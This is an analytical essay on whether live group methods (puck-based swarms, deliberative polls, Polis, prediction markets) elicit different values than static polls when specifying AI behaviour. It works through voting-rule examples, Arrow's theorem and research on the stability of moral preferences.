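# Do live group methods elicit different values than static polls? Swarms, deliberative polls, prediction markets and votes as ways to specify AI behaviour

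## What it means to ask a group for its values

Collective value elicitation means asking a group of people how something ought to be done and combining their answers into one result. Governments and pollsters have long done this, and companies that build AI systems have more recently begun to do it to help decide how their models should behave. The methods fall into two broad kinds. In a static poll, each person answers alone and a fixed rule then combines the answers. In interactive aggregation, participants see, discuss or react to each other's input before anyone records the group's result. If the same people would express different values in a poll than in a live group, the choice of method partly determines how the model will behave, and the developer needs to know which result to trust.

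### One question put four ways

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to rate criteria for a good chatbot reply to a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants wrote some of the criteria themselves. A criterion against unrequested moral or religious commentary got a positive rating, and so did one in favour of pointing out patriarchal power dynamics and the drawbacks for women.

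To run a survey, a developer recruits a sample, shows each person a prompt with several possible replies, and collects the answers privately. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such survey, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. A developer can then combine the rankings with a rule, such as averaging them, to get a group result.

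In a puck-based swarm, participants log in at the same time and see the possible answers spaced around the screen, with a movable disc (the puck) between them. Each person drags a graphical magnet to pull the puck towards an answer, and the magnet pulls harder the closer it is to the puck. Everyone watches the puck move and can change direction at any time, but nobody exchanges words. *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* (2021) describes this as a closed loop, in which members see the group's current state and their reactions immediately change it. Rosenberg and Willcox, who work at Unanimous AI, the company that makes the system, report in *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* (2018) that a typical decision takes 10 to 60 seconds. They add that the software estimates each person's conviction from their movements and weights their pull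 accordingly.

A deliberative poll takes much longer. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for moderated small-group discussions and question sessions with competing experts. Participants then answer the same questionnaire again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers. When the Stanford lab and Meta ran such a poll on AI chatbots in October 2023, participants talked in groups of around 8 to 12 and then questioned a panel of six experts, according to Democracy Technologies.

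A prediction market cannot answer this question directly, because no later event will settle whether the chatbot should have spoken up. The developer would have to ask about something that can be checked later, such as whether most respondents to a survey next spring will say that the chatbot should have kept its moral views to itself. Traders would buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if most respondents say so, and the developer would read a price of 63 cents as a 63% chance. The result is a forecast of other people's values and need not reflect the traders' own.

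### Why the authors of a constitution ask

The answer to the Senegal question would go into a constitution, a set of written principles for how an AI model should behave. Developers use a constitution to train the model or to judge its replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) stresses that the principles are in natural language. This makes public input practical, because people who can't work with a model's code can still object to a sentence.

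*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) governs Anthropic's Claude models and has final authority over the company's other guidance. It already contains a rule close to the Senegal case. Claude should generally avoid volunteering opinions on political topics, much as most professionals do when dealing with the public. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five core values in October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

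People cannot use technical skill to determine whether a rule about unsolicited opinions is a good one, so somebody has to choose. OpenAI says it consults the public because no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and because a model's defaults are powerful even where users can adjust them. It has also presented public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Askell and Carlsmith aim for value judgments that a wide range of affected people can feel reasonably comfortable with. Whether a judgment meets that aim depends partly on what people outside the company will accept, which the company cannot check by consulting its own staff.

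Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that polls usually cover few judgments, allow no discussion and can be sensitive to wording. Deliberative exercises fix some of these problems but take a lot of time, which favours people who have it to spare. Tessler and colleagues borrow a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, in which broad participation, equal influence and careful thought tend to trade off against each other. A mass vote gives broad participation and equal influence without careful thought, while a deliberative poll gives equal influence and careful thought, but only to a small sample.

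### Forecasts have answer keys and values do not

Researchers can measure how accurate a group method is at forecasting by comparing its predictions with what happened. No event will reveal whether a chatbot should have commented on polygyny, so choosing the method with the best record of accuracy is much less useful here than it seems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of argument for majority rule. The epistemic kind treats voting as a way to find the truth, and it rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a matter of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than 1/2 but less than 1, and the voters' judgments are independent of each other given the fact, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being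 right approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time.

Take away *X* and *p* no longer means anything, because there is nothing for the voters to be right about 60% of the time. What survives is the procedural kind of argument, which concerns how a method treats people and options. For a choice between two options, the theorist Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change sides. None of this requires a correct answer. (Condorcet's independence condition is also a problem for live groups, even on factual questions, since their members see each other's answers by design. The theorem tolerates some dependence, but how much depends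 on its structure.)

Values may have an *X*; Askell and Carlsmith leave open the possibility of a true, universal ethics. But a researcher scoring a swarm against a survey needs correct answers that people already agree on, and there are none. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) treats this lack of agreed ground truth as a reason to aggregate people's opinions instead.

The distinction matters most for swarms, because much of the published case for them is about accuracy. IEEE reports an experiment in which 302 people took a test on naming the emotion in photographs of people's eyes and got 31.5% of the questions wrong. Teams of three to six people, working as swarms, got 15.3% wrong. But that test has an answer key, so the result gives a developer no reason to think that the same teams would express their values better.

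Rosenberg and Willcox came closer to the problem of values, because they studied people whose interests conflicted. Participants chose between three fruits, and each had a private table of what they would earn, from nothing to 25 cents, if the group settled on each fruit. The researchers counted the fruit with the highest total payout as the correct answer. Swarms found it on 82% of 100 questions, against roughly 60% for three voting rules whose results the researchers calculated for comparison. There was a correct answer only because the researchers had put everyone's preferences in cents and decided to judge by the sum, and people who disagree about moral commentary have no such common unit.

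Real questions for a constitution usually involve both values and facts. For example, whether a chatbot should volunteer a moral opinion depends partly on whether users ignore moral advice they didn't ask for. A participant who learns such a fact may change their answer without changing their values.

### Three ways that results can differ

The claim that two methods "elicit different values" can mean that individuals change their answers. For example, someone who wanted the chatbot to stay silent may want it to speak after hearing another participant's argument or seeing the puck move the other way. Most people mean this when they compare live groups with polls.

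The results can also differ when nobody changes an answer, because the methods combine the same answers by different rules. One of the payout tables from the fruit experiment shows how easily this happens. Members of one camp earned 20 cents for apple, 5 for orange and nothing for grape. Members of the other earned 15 cents for orange, 10 for grape and 5 for apple. If the camps are equal in size, each pair of opponents contributes the following:

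| Option | First choices | Points for rank (2, 1, 0) | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 2 | 25 cents |
| Orange | 1 | 3 | 20 cents |
| Grape | 0 | 1 | 10 cents |

Counting first choices produces a tie between apple and orange. Orange wins under the Borda count, which gives points for rank, and apple wins when the money is added up.

The same thing happened to the Senegal question. Hitzig and colleagues released a full list of criteria and a short one, which keeps at most four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. The full list includes a criterion against unrequested moral commentary. The short list omits it but keeps instructions to mention the effects on gender equality and to keep a neutral tone. A developer who read only the short list could easily conclude that the public wanted the subject of gender equality raised.

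Finally, different options or principles can reach the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey in advance and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback, although participants could add criteria of their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 project in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. They could also submit new statements, so concerns the organisers had not thought of could enter the ranking.

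These explanations should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. In *Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) had people rate rankings of divisive policy issues produced by a swarm, a Borda count and a majority vote. People often found both the swarm and Borda rankings significantly more satisfactory than the majority ranking. A Borda count is a static poll, so some of the swarm's advantage over majority voting may come from using more information than a simple vote does. A developer could get that part of the advantage from an ordinary survey with a better counting rule.

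### Four tests for a change in values

When people's answers change during a group session, the developer still has to find out whether anyone's values changed. Four checks help, and each addresses an explanation for the change that the others don't rule out.

A retest baseline measures how much answers change when the same people answer twice with no group session in between. Answers can change because people misread questions, get tired, or have no firm view and pick something. If 20 in 100 participants switch sides after a swarm, but 15 would have switched anyway, the swarm accounts for little of the switching. Averages can hide switching because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the baseline has to track individuals.

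A control group deals with everything else that happens between the two surveys, such as a scandal about chatbots in the news. The usual calculation is a difference in differences:

effect of the session = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support for volunteering moral opinions rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 47% among controls, the estimated effect of deliberation is 5 points, not 12. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) made this comparison for its chatbot poll with Meta. MediaPost reports 1,545 participants and about 1,108 controls, who completed two surveys without deliberating. Such a control group can also serve as a retest baseline if the researchers report how many of its members changed their answers.

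Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a study in which people who discussed a policy issue with an AI model tended to shift their views in the same direction as participants in earlier deliberative polls on that issue. The control group did not, so the researchers could attribute the shift to discussing the topic and not merely to using a chatbot.

Neither check can distinguish conviction from going along with the group. To do that, researchers need a private re-survey, in which participants answer the same question alone after the session. In the fruit experiment, the payout tables stayed fixed while the puck was moving, so participants' preferences didn't change. Yet the groups converged, under a rule that paid nothing if they failed twice to agree within 60 seconds. Participants who stood to earn little from the winning fruit had either given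 way or been outpulled. If the question had been about moral commentary, an observer could easily have mistaken that for persuasion. The timing of the re-survey also matters. In a deliberative poll, participants complete the last questionnaire at the end of the weekend, as openDemocracy describes, so it can show what they think straight after the discussion but not whether they still think it a month later.

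The remaining test is whether people who did not take part accept the result. A constitution affects everyone who uses the model, but even a sincere and lasting change of mind may be limited to the few hundred people who took part. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back even to its own participants, and lists this among the study's limitations. Hitzig and colleagues later had 297 newcomers and 685 of the original participants rank new replies. In both groups, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria also predicted newcomers' preferences, but only modestly better than chance.

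Willcox and colleagues ran the test on a swarm. Participants rated the swarm's ranking 9.6% more satisfactory than the majority vote's, and non-participants rated it 6.5% more satisfactory. Outsiders may approve of a result only because they share the participants' politics, but the preference held when the outside group contained 10% more Labour voters than the group that had produced the rankings.

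## Counting answers given alone: votes, scores and Polis

A static poll needs a rule for turning separate answers into one result. In plurality voting, each person names one option and the option with the most votes wins. In a Borda count, each person ranks the options, each option earns points for its place in every ranking (2, 1 and 0 when there are three), and the highest total wins. Condorcet pairwise voting compares the options two at a time to find which one more people prefer. In the version Rosenberg and Willcox used, an option's score is its wins minus its losses. In score voting, each person gives every option a number and the organiser adds up each option's numbers.

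The fruit payouts from their swarm experiment show how far these rules can diverge. For Apple, Orange and Grape, group A's payouts were 20, 5 and 0 cents, and group B's were 5, 15 and 10. With groups of equal size, it is again enough to count one member of each:

| Rule | Apple | Orange | Grape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 0 | Tie |
| Borda count | 2 | 3 | 1 | Orange |
| Condorcet (wins minus losses) | 0 | +1 | −1 | Orange |
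| Summed scores, in cents | 25 | 20 | 10 | Apple |
| Summed scores, each person using the full 0–10 scale | 10 | 12.5 | 5 | Orange |

Orange ranks first in the Condorcet row because it has the only pairwise win, as both groups prefer it to Grape. Apple ties with Orange, because each group prefers its own favourite, and with Grape, which group B prefers to Apple. This ranking depends on the scoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a Condorcet winner as an option that at least ties with every other, and by that definition both Apple and Orange qualify.

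The last row uses the same rule as the row above but reverses the result. Suppose a survey asks for scores from 0 to 10, and everyone gives their favourite a 10 and least favourite a 0. Group A's scores for Apple, Orange and Grape become 10, 2.5 and 0, and group B's become 0, 10 and 5. Nobody's values have changed, but a point now stands for 2 cents in group A and 1 cent in group B, and Orange wins.

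Surveys about AI behaviour also need rules for collecting and combining answers. Hitzig and colleagues had people rate criteria for chatbot replies from −10 to +10, and multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. Each criterion written by a participant had only one rater, because nobody else saw it. For the rankings of whole replies, they averaged each reply's position, which amounts to a Borda count. Inclusive.AI, one of ten teams in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), instead gave participants a budget of voting tokens to spread across many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt about each.

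Any comparison with a live method has to allow for these effects of the rule and the scale. A swarm responds to how hard people pull, while a plurality poll discards everything except first choices, so the two could disagree even if seeing the puck had no effect on anybody. A fair test would ask the same people for the strength of their preferences, measure it in the same way and combine it by the same rule, leaving the live feedback as the only difference. Rosenberg and Willcox compared their swarms with the first three rules in the table and left out summed scores. Adding up honestly reported payouts would have found the "correct" fruit on every question, because that is how they defined it. (People with money at stake might well exaggerate their scores, but they can exaggerate with a magnet as well.)

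### What Arrow's theorem covers

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property one would want. His theorem applies when at least two people rank at least three options and the rule has to produce a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
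- It always produces a complete group ranking that does not go round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, as the fruit example shows. Suppose the members of group B come to like Grape less and now rank Orange first, Apple second and Grape last. Nobody has changed their mind about Apple and Orange, yet those two are now tied with Borda scores of 3. Orange's lead had depended on where group B placed Grape, which was never going to win. The wins-minus-losses score has the same fault. An organiser who shows participants four candidate replies should therefore expect the weak ones to affect which strong one wins.

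Plurality voting also breaks the fourth condition, and it can produce worse results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of voters put *x* first and the rest split their first choices equally between *y* and *z*. Plurality makes *x* the winner even though 66% of voters rank it last. Plain pairwise majority voting meets the fourth condition but fails the second. If a third of voters rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the last third *z*, *x*, *y*, then two-thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*.

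Such circles cannot arise when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own favourite. The amount of moral commentary in a chatbot's reply, from none to a great deal, might be such a case. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then wins every pairing. Some theorists think that discussion helps people see the options along the same line. The encyclopedia describes data from deliberative polls as consistent with this but calls for more evidence.

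Arrow's theorem covers only voting rules that use rankings, such as plurality, Borda and Condorcet. It does not cover score voting, because scores carry more information than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that good social choices need this extra information. Arrow thought it meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, and the last two rows of the fruit table show why this is a serious objection. A puck-based swarm also uses more than rankings, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. This is not a reason to prefer swarms to surveys, because a survey can ask for ratings.

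### How Polis finds agreement between groups

In the surveys described so far, the organisers decide most of what people are asked. Polis, an open-source web tool from 2012, lets participants write much of the questionnaire. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used it, and Anthropic used it to draft a constitution with about 1,000 Americans. The paper *Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describes how the tool works.

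An organiser posts a broad question and usually some opening statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can submit short statements of their own, which others vote on if the moderators approve them. Participants cannot reply to statements.

The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills in missing votes with the average vote on that statement and leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions along which the votes vary most, giving a map on which people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups, and the software chooses the number of groups that separates them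 most cleanly.

Organisers can then sort the statements by group-informed consensus, which measures how far every group tends to agree. The formula appears in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the non-profit behind Polis. For each group, take the number of agree votes plus 1 and divide it by the number of all votes plus 2. Then multiply the results together:

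consensus = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate for a group start at one half when nobody in it has voted. Suppose that a large group and a small group vote on two statements about the Senegal question:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All voters | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out moral commentary | 93 of 98 | 3 of 18 | 83% | 0.94 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
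| Mention the effects on women without judging | 69 of 98 | 14 of 18 | 72% | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53 |

A simple count of agree votes ranks the first statement highest. Polis ranks the second highest, because the small group's opposition lowers the first one's score. The formula gives a small group as much influence as a large one, rather than representing groups in proportion to their size.

The ranking depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. If both groups in the example had contained the same mix of people, the first statement would have ranked higher. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the grouping is hard to reproduce. Polis starts each round of calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. For 112 of the conversations, Gelauff recalculated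 the number of groups from the final votes alone. The result matched Polis's number in 70 of them and was usually higher in the rest. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. Still, a statement may count as common ground because of one grouping when the same votes could equally well have produced another.

The map that the software uses to group people also leaves out a lot of the variation in their votes. In a 2015 conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan, the first direction captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, according to Small and colleagues, so more than two-thirds was missing from the map.

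Polis sits between a static poll and interactive aggregation. Participants read one another's statements, and may answer later questions differently after seeing a consideration that is new to them. But they can't argue back, ask for reasons or press someone to change a vote. Small and colleagues say they deliberately left out reply threads to make it harder to drag a conversation off topic.

How interactive Polis is depends on whether organisers show participants a live picture of the opinion groups, a simpler display of popular and divisive statements, or nothing. One of the tool's goals, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, is to help participants see where they stand among the others. With the picture switched on, people can see the state of the group before they vote, much as they can in a swarm. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the picture could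 bias votes, and in 2021 they knew of no study that had measured its effect.

Other people's votes still influence participants when the display is off, because they help determine which statement comes next. The software is designed to favour statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people tend to agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone supports is 121 times as likely to come up as an otherwise similar one everyone opposes. A software bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations from that period followed a different rule from earlier ones. Early participants also miss statements added after they leave, and only about 8.5% are known to come back for a second session. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available, so two people in the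 same conversation may have voted on largely different statements.

### Wording, order and the passage of time

All these methods treat each answer as a report of something the person already thinks. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their findings to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its replies. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have made one up because they were asked. Later work found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They may even choose A over B and then give B the higher score,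 so a ranking poll and a rating poll can get conflicting answers from the same person.

The wording of a statement can greatly affect whether people agree with it. In the Uber conversation, opponents of the company tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. The two camps also disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that fair regulation was important. Small and colleagues rightly present this as a strength of letting participants write the statements, but it also means that a topic can look divisive or settled depending on which statement people happened to vote on.

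Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the scores that the same person gave to two differently worded requests with the same meaning. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, and a rater could reasonably have seen differences that the researchers did not. But the inconsistency did not cancel out across raters, since less consistent raters judged content about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

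Raters can also be consistent but interpret a question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking twice will not reveal this, since each rater will repeat their first answer. This is a serious problem for principles written in ordinary language, and researchers would have to ask people what they took the words to mean.

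The best retest figures on moral questions come from a series of studies about kidney transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case, and 12% to 14% of the time when the case was controversial. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain these changes, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

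Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the same case changed about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to decide were, if anything, slightly less stable, which again suggests that inattention isn't the main cause. The researchers reshuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them each time, and order can influence choices, so some of the instability may come from presentation rather than the passage of time.

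These percentages measure how often people depart from their own most common answer, which understates how often they would change their answer on a retest. Someone who gives their most common answer 90% of the time, with each answer independent of the last, will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A before-and-after comparison needs this larger figure as its baseline, and the baseline has to come from questions of similar difficulty. If 12% of participants switched sides after a live session, that would be remarkable on a question where nearly everyone agreed but ordinary on a hard one.

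Kidney allocation is quite different from chatbot behaviour, and there is much less retest data on AI replies. *PRISM*, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, contains some repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points differently. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed more than half of the cases to people having no real preference and about a third to preferences formed on the spot, such as when someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The 44 cases illustrate instability but don't measure how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

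*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a proper but tiny retest. Ten people compared pairs of AI replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it gives developers a reason to record how strongly people prefer a reply, because strong preferences seem more likely to last.

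Many of the OpenAI grant teams testing ways for the public to set rules for AI found that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next, according to OpenAI. In its summary, the company gives no rates and does not say whether the teams questioned the same people twice, so some of the change could have come from different people taking part. OpenAI concluded that a good process should be thorough enough to reach values that are hard to change, and sensitive or frequent enough to pick up real shifts. It lists the failure to capture how principles shift over time among the limitations of its later survey on the Model Spec. The participants who returned for that survey's follow-up ranked new replies, so their answers do not show how often people change their rankings of the same replies.

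Even a good retest would not show which answer to use. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A developer should give more weight to the earlier answers if these participants were getting tired, but to the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

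## Live feedback without words: the puck-based swarm

Participants in a puck-based swarm can see where the group is heading but can't give reasons, so swarms are a good way to test the effect of live feedback by itself. If the same people produce one result in a survey and another in a swarm, the difference can't come from arguments made during the swarm.

### What happens in a session

The organiser usually chooses the answer options in advance, although Rosenberg (2016) says that participants can also suggest options during the session. In one of Rosenberg's examples, 90 people chose a top priority for Congress from six options. The puck starts in the middle of the screen. The software gives it simulated mass, damping and friction, so a brief tug does not move it far.

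Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer explain in *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms* that a magnet pulls harder the closer it is to the puck, but exerts no force if it touches the rim. A magnet that stays still loses its pull as the puck moves away, so people have to keep adjusting their magnets to keep their influence, even if they haven't changed their minds. The designers want influence to depend on continued effort, but a participant with a slow connection or a shaky hand presumably loses influence just as one who has stopped caring does.

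A pull towards one answer also works against others. Rosenberg presents this as an advantage, because people can hold back options they dislike while supporting the one they want. The effect on each rival depends on where the answers are. With six answers at the corners of a hexagon and the puck in the centre, a pull of strength *F* towards one corner contributes *F* × cos θ towards a corner θ degrees away. The puck is therefore pulled towards the two neighbouring answers at half strength, away from the next two at half strength, and away from the opposite answer at full strength.

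The layout could therefore affect the result. Suppose 100 people pull equally hard on the moral commentary question. Forty want the chatbot to say nothing, 35 want a brief mention of the drawbacks, and 25 want a full moral discussion. If "nothing" is at 0 degrees, "brief mention" at 120 and "full discussion" at 300, the last two groups largely cancel out, and the puck starts moving at about 14 degrees, towards "nothing". If "full discussion" is at 180 degrees instead, the puck starts at about 95 degrees, and the nearest answer is "brief mention". People can react after that, and the software may correct for the layout. Still, an organiser would be wise to repeat important questions with the answers in different places.

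The software also weights each person's pull by their apparent conviction, which it judges by tracking their behaviour every 250 milliseconds (Rosenberg and Willcox, *Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, 2019). In their study of British voters, Willcox and colleagues describe participants as ranging from entrenched to flexible to fickle. *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists*, a test of the platform by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, lists further inputs, including group size, people's initial preferences and whether the answers form a scale. It also describes the algorithm as proprietary. So a swarm does not give each person an equal vote, and a developer who used one to write a constitution could not publish the rule that weighted the public's input unless the company released it.

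A session ends when the puck reaches an answer, or after 60 seconds if it hasn't. If time runs out, Rosenberg and Willcox advise rewording the question and asking again. When the group reaches an answer, the company calculates a score between 0 and 1, called Brainpower, from how fast the group converged and how well its members' pulls lined up. Most scores fall between 0.65 and 0.95. The company treats the score as a measure of how strongly the group feels, but a group whose minority gives up quickly could also score highly.

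A swarm's leading answer can change within one session. Rosenberg and Willcox describe 87 Republican voters who used a swarm to predict the winner of their party's 2016 presidential primary. At the start, Marco Rubio was slightly ahead of Donald Trump and Ted Cruz. Twenty seconds later the group had correctly settled on Trump, with a Brainpower of 0.72.

A group picks only one option per session, so ranking several options takes multiple sessions. Willcox and colleagues asked groups to choose the least important of six policy objectives. They removed that one and repeated the question until two were left, then asked which of those was more important. A full ranking took five rounds, and groups could not go back to correct an early mistake.

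### Bees, brains and the case for swarming

The model for the puck-based swarm is a honeybee colony looking for a new home. Rosenberg writes that scout bees search about 30 square miles and return with dozens of possible sites. They show support for a site with body vibrations called waggle dances, and the colony decides once enough scouts favour the same site. Citing the biologist Thomas Seeley, Rosenberg says the bees find the best site more than 80% of the time.

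Models of this process closely resemble models of how brains decide. In the Usher–McClelland model, which Rosenberg and his colleagues often cite, groups of neurons compete on behalf of different options. For two options, A and B:

change in support for A = new evidence for A − leak × support for A − inhibition × support for B + noise

The "leak" means that support fades unless renewed, and "inhibition" means that support for one option suppresses support for the other. An option wins when its support passes a threshold. In a swarm, the magnet falling behind the puck corresponds to the leak, and the pull against rival answers to inhibition.

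This explains where the design came from, but it's weak evidence that the design works for people's values, because some sites really are better for bees than others and the whole colony benefits from finding one. The lesson to draw from the bees is also disputed. *Independence and Interdependence* (List and Vermeule, 2010) uses the honeybee model to argue that in many group decisions, people should influence each other when setting the agenda but judge independently when choosing. A typical puck-based swarm does the reverse, since the organiser sets the agenda and the participants influence each other's choices.

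The company's more practical argument is against surveys. Rosenberg and Willcox argue that people report their own feelings unreliably, and that two people who give the same number on a rating scale may mean different things by it. The fruit payouts already showed that this problem with scales is real. Instead of asking for ratings, a swarm records how people behave while others pull against them. But group behaviour has its own distortions. Rosenberg describes participants changing position to break deadlocks or to block options they dislike. Their positions then reflect both what they want and what they think can win.

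### School subjects: the clearest comparison with a survey

Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer made the most direct comparison. They asked 238 people in ten groups how important it was to have taken a class in each of 25 subjects, such as algebra, before leaving high school. Everyone first answered alone in an online survey, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group then answered the same questions as a swarm. The groups reached an answer within the time limit in all 250 sessions, taking 18.8 seconds on average.

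The researchers recorded each person's first pull, made within the first second, before the others' behaviour had much time to affect it. These pulls averaged 0.10 higher than the survey answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that using a magnet instead of a survey form did not in itself raise or lower answers.

By the end of the sessions, people's answers were 0.70 higher on average than in the survey. Willcox and colleagues treated this rise as a bias and removed it before comparing individual subjects, by rescaling the survey and swarm answers so that each set had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After this, 11 of the 25 subjects still differed significantly. Five were rated more important in the swarm and six less important. With 25 tests at the 5% level, one would expect only one or two such differences by chance.

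The normalisation makes sense for ranking subjects but is less suitable for deciding which ones are important enough. A developer who adopted every principle with an average rating of at least 4 would adopt more of them after a rise of 0.70, and would want to know why the ratings rose, which the researchers don't explain.

People mostly stuck to their first choice, pulling for it about 80% of the time, but 44% switched at least once. (The researchers don't specify whether this was once per question or once in the whole series.) People who switched usually moved one step towards the group's median answer or all the way to it. Apart from people who had started at the median, very few moved away from it. The researchers see this as compromise between a person's own view and the answers others support.

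Some movement towards the middle would happen even without the group. A person who starts at 5 can only go down, and a person who picked an extreme answer carelessly will probably correct it towards the middle. Measuring how much the group added would require a retest baseline. The study almost contains one, because each person answered the same question in the survey and again with their first pull. But the researchers report only that the averages were close, which could hide many individual changes in opposite directions. They published the data, so somebody else could count those changes. The same data could show how often ten different groups reached the same answer to the same question, which matters to anyone who can run only one swarm.

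I think the difference between the two methods is real. Participants' first pulls resembled the survey but their later ones did not, and they had no arguments to respond to in between. The study cannot show whether anyone left with a different opinion about drug education or algebra, because nobody asked them again in private. The data don't distinguish someone who gave way to finish a question in 20 seconds from someone who had second thoughts.

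### Fruit payouts: finding the option worth most in total

In the fruit-payout experiment, Rosenberg and Willcox removed part of that uncertainty by fixing what each person wanted. They divided 170 people into seven test groups and split each into two camps with conflicting payouts.

Nobody actually voted in the comparison. The researchers assumed that people would vote for whatever paid them most. The results for the 100 tasks were as follows, with the fruit that paid the group most in total as the best option:

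| Method | Best option | Wrong option | Tie | Success rate after splitting ties | Average loss against the best possible payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 35% | 10% | 55% | 62.5% | 11.5% |
| Condorcet | 49% | 27% | 24% | 60.3% | 10.3% |
| Borda count | 52% | 33% | 15% | 58.3% | 10.6% |
| Swarm | 82% | – | – | 82% | 4.7% |

Two camps of equal size with different favourites will always tie under plurality voting, and over half of the plurality results were ties. The researchers counted a two-way tie that included the best fruit as half a success, so the 62.5% depends heavily on how ties were scored. The difference also looks smaller when measured in money. The swarms earned about 95% of the maximum possible, and the voting rules would have earned about 89% or 90%.

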